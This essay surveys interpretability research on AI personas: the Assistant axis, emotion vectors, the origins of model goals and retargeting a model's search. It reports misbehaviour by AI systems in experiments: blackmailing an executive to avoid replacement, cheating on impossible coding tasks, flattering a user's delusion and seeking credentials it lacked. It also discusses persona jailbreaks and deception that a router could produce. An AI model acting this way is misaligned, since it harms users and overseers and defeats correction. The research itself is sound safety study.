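If training selects one character among many, the Assistant should have a position among the others. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that position in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a swarm, and asked it 240 questions in each role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the responses that expressed the role. In all three models, these averages varied most along a direction from fantastical characters to professional ones, and the ordinary Assistant was close to the professional end.

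The Assistant axis is the average activation of the ordinary Assistant minus the average over the roles the model fully played. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to stop describing themselves as AI systems. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally gave its real name, but under steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

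The researchers also steered two models that had not yet had assistant training, using the axis from their trained versions. When steered towards the Assistant, these models more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of jobs such as therapist or consultant. Much of the Assistant's character therefore seems to come from representations of helpful people.

Lu and colleagues also tracked the models over long conversations with simulated users. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the model's position, but hardly predicted how far the position had moved since the previous reply. So the position depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been before.

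To stop such drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum score along the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, h is the activation and τ is the minimum, then:

capped activation = h − min(v·h − τ, 0)v

With v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and τ = 3, the score is 2, so the formula adds 1 × v. The result is (2.6, 1.8), which scores 3. An activation that already scores more than 3 stays the same. Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

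The axis measures similarity to the Assistant, not goodness. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

### Whose emotion does a vector represent?

Emotions seem to need someone who has them, so they are a useful test of whether a concept belongs to a particular character. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that also varied in neutral dialogues.

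The resulting vectors responded to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as the Assistant's, and mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. For example, when a user said they felt great after taking a dangerous overdose of Tylenol, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user was not afraid.

In another experiment, the researchers generated dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. They found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and a nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's emotion. The same sets applied whether the Assistant or the user was speaking, and the researchers found very similar sets when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2".

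They also searched for a lasting mood by training a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. In five kinds of dialogue, it picked the right emotion from 15 options between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent by chance. But on ordinary documents it activated very weakly, and the texts that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training data. A mood could still exist in a form they did not test, since the model can use attention to look up an earlier emotion when it becomes relevant.

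These vectors nevertheless affect what the Assistant does. The researchers tested an early version of the model in the blackmail scenario, where Kyle, the executive in charge of replacing it, is having an affair. They steered at a strength of 5 per cent of the typical length of an activation.

| Steering | Responses with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
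| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so positive emotions did not simply make the model behave better. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail at first, but stronger steering reduced it because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. On impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5 per cent at the most negative steering strength for "desperate" to about 70 per cent at the most positive. In one steered transcript, the model cheated without any visible sign of desperation.

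Sofroniew and colleagues call these representations "functional emotions" and say the results do not show that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes part of the comparison with people. In humans, an emotion does not have one uniform pattern of brain activity, and it reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. Claude's vectors change its output without that kind of reorganisation. This criticism is about how closely the vectors resemble human emotions, and does not cast doubt on their effect on blackmail.

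### The cost of seeing an agent where there is none

A person who thinks of a "deception" feature as a deceiver may read its activity as an intention to deceive, but the feature could also be active because the model is reading about a liar or suspects the user of lying. The "desperate" vector could easily be misread in the same way. In a blackmail transcript, its activity rose sharply when the model read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. An alarm based on this vector would have gone off because of Kyle's desperation, before the model had decided anything.

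Attributing misbehaviour to one feature can also lead to a poor fix. A developer who removed only the toxic persona feature from GPT-4o might prevent some illegal advice but leave the sarcastic features that cause factual errors. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise expect behaviours such as blackmail to depend on many interacting representations, not all of them human-like.

Even a good character may behave badly. One user told Claude that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed and suggested a test. With the "loving" vector amplified, it called the supposed ability a "profound gift". Steering with the "peaceful" and "relaxed" emotion vectors also made destructive actions more common in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

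### The cost of missing one

Marks and colleagues describe several views of where a model's goals could come from. In one, the network has its own goals, and a popular image for this is the "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters, and only the characters can have goals. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism called a router chooses which character to run.

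A router that picks which character answers could make a model deceptive even if none of its characters are. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to write as Bob for that question and as Alice for most others. Someone looking for a representation of lying might then find nothing, because Bob sincerely doesn't know the answer and Alice never gets the question.

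Networks can also learn to pursue goals without any characters to draw on. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go programs that started from random weights and used no human games. Marks and colleagues think that training will usually reuse the characters a model already has, because reuse is simpler, but that much longer training on unfamiliar tasks could produce something new.

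One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences appear outside its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that offered it a task it likes if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. It favoured the result that led to the better task across 50 versions, while the model without assistant training gave both results about equal probability.

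This counts against the view that the trained model only predicts what a user would write. The network itself might have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits might carry over into other voices, or the model might have learned to tell stories that turn out well for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues do not think current evidence shows which explanation is right. They also warn that researchers may find features inherited from human text easier to interpret than newly learned ones, which would make models look more human-like than they are.

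### Retargeting the search

If a model did contain a planning process, an engineer might be able to give it a different goal. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The plan has three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept for what people want it to aim at, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the general search process that the model uses to make plans.
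3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

The plan assumes that the AI forms concepts much like ours and that its search can work towards many different goals. People would still have to choose a goal, but they would no longer have to train it into the AI and hope that the AI learned the right one.

Critics doubt that the search would be so easy to redirect. A chess program searches through possible moves, but it relies on shortcuts for judging who is likely to win and on tables of solved endgames. These would be little help if its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, helps to find a route between any two points. He also notes that people can take on very different tasks, from finding housing for guests to setting rules for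 a website. But an employee who accepts a task still has other motives, and it is unclear whether changing the task would change those.

A second objection is that the concept may not exist in the model in a usable form. "Love" and "humour" may depend on how human minds work, and an AI with a different kind of mind may not form the same concepts. Wentworth thinks engineers would probably have to write the goal in the model's internal language instead of picking out a ready-made concept. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

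A concept that works well on ordinary examples could still fail when a planner tries to maximise it. In the earlier example, the "cat" direction was (2, −1, 2) and both cat texts scored 11. The activation (0, −100, 0) looks nothing like either of them but scores 100, so maximising the score would not necessarily lead a planner to cats.

Wentworth accepts that a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous in a superintelligent system, so he would not rely on the plan there. For weaker systems, he suggests retargeting the search repeatedly during training and choosing a goal that fails gracefully, such as one that leaves people able to correct the system. He adds that an AI without a general search process may be less dangerous. But a system built from specialised shortcuts could still do a lot of harm.

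The plan requires a place in the model where an engineer could enter a goal for the model to plan towards. In the persona experiments, the toxic persona feature and the Assistant axis change a character's traits, but neither provides a place to enter such a goal.

### What would show an internal agent

Friedman and Duede discuss criteria for intentions that the philosopher Williams applied to language models. An intention functions to make the world match its content. It can concern distant outcomes and be abstract enough to be satisfied in several ways. It involves commitment, meaning it is fairly stable and resists reconsideration, and it plays a part in wider planning. Williams found that some internal representations, such as those for a planned rhyme, meet some but not all of these criteria.

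A planned rhyme affects only the next few words. Stronger evidence of an internal agent would be a process that pursues the same outcome in different contexts and finds a new route when researchers block the old one. If they suspected that part of a model was trying to obtain passwords, they could give the model unrelated tasks, remove the easiest way to get a password, and see whether the same internal process leads it to try another way. If they then edited the represented goal, the model's plans should change to match in all of those tasks.

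Adapting to an obstacle is not enough to make an internal concept an agent. The new route would also have to depend on what the model predicts its actions will lead to. When researchers ablate an attention head, for example, later layers sometimes compensate, but this does not mean that those layers plan anything. Researchers would also have to hide any plan the model had written down, because the model could otherwise follow it by rereading the text. The goal need not be active at every token, however, since attention can retrieve it when needed.

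The whole model's behaviour is easier to observe. When Claude Mythos Preview lacked signing credentials, the whole system adapted and kept looking for them, but this does not make the feature for risky code an agent. To find out whether the goal belonged to the Assistant or to something else in the network, researchers could change the character the model writes as and repeat the test. If the goal persisted through many such changes and still guided new plans, that would be much better evidence of a separate agent than any label on a feature.
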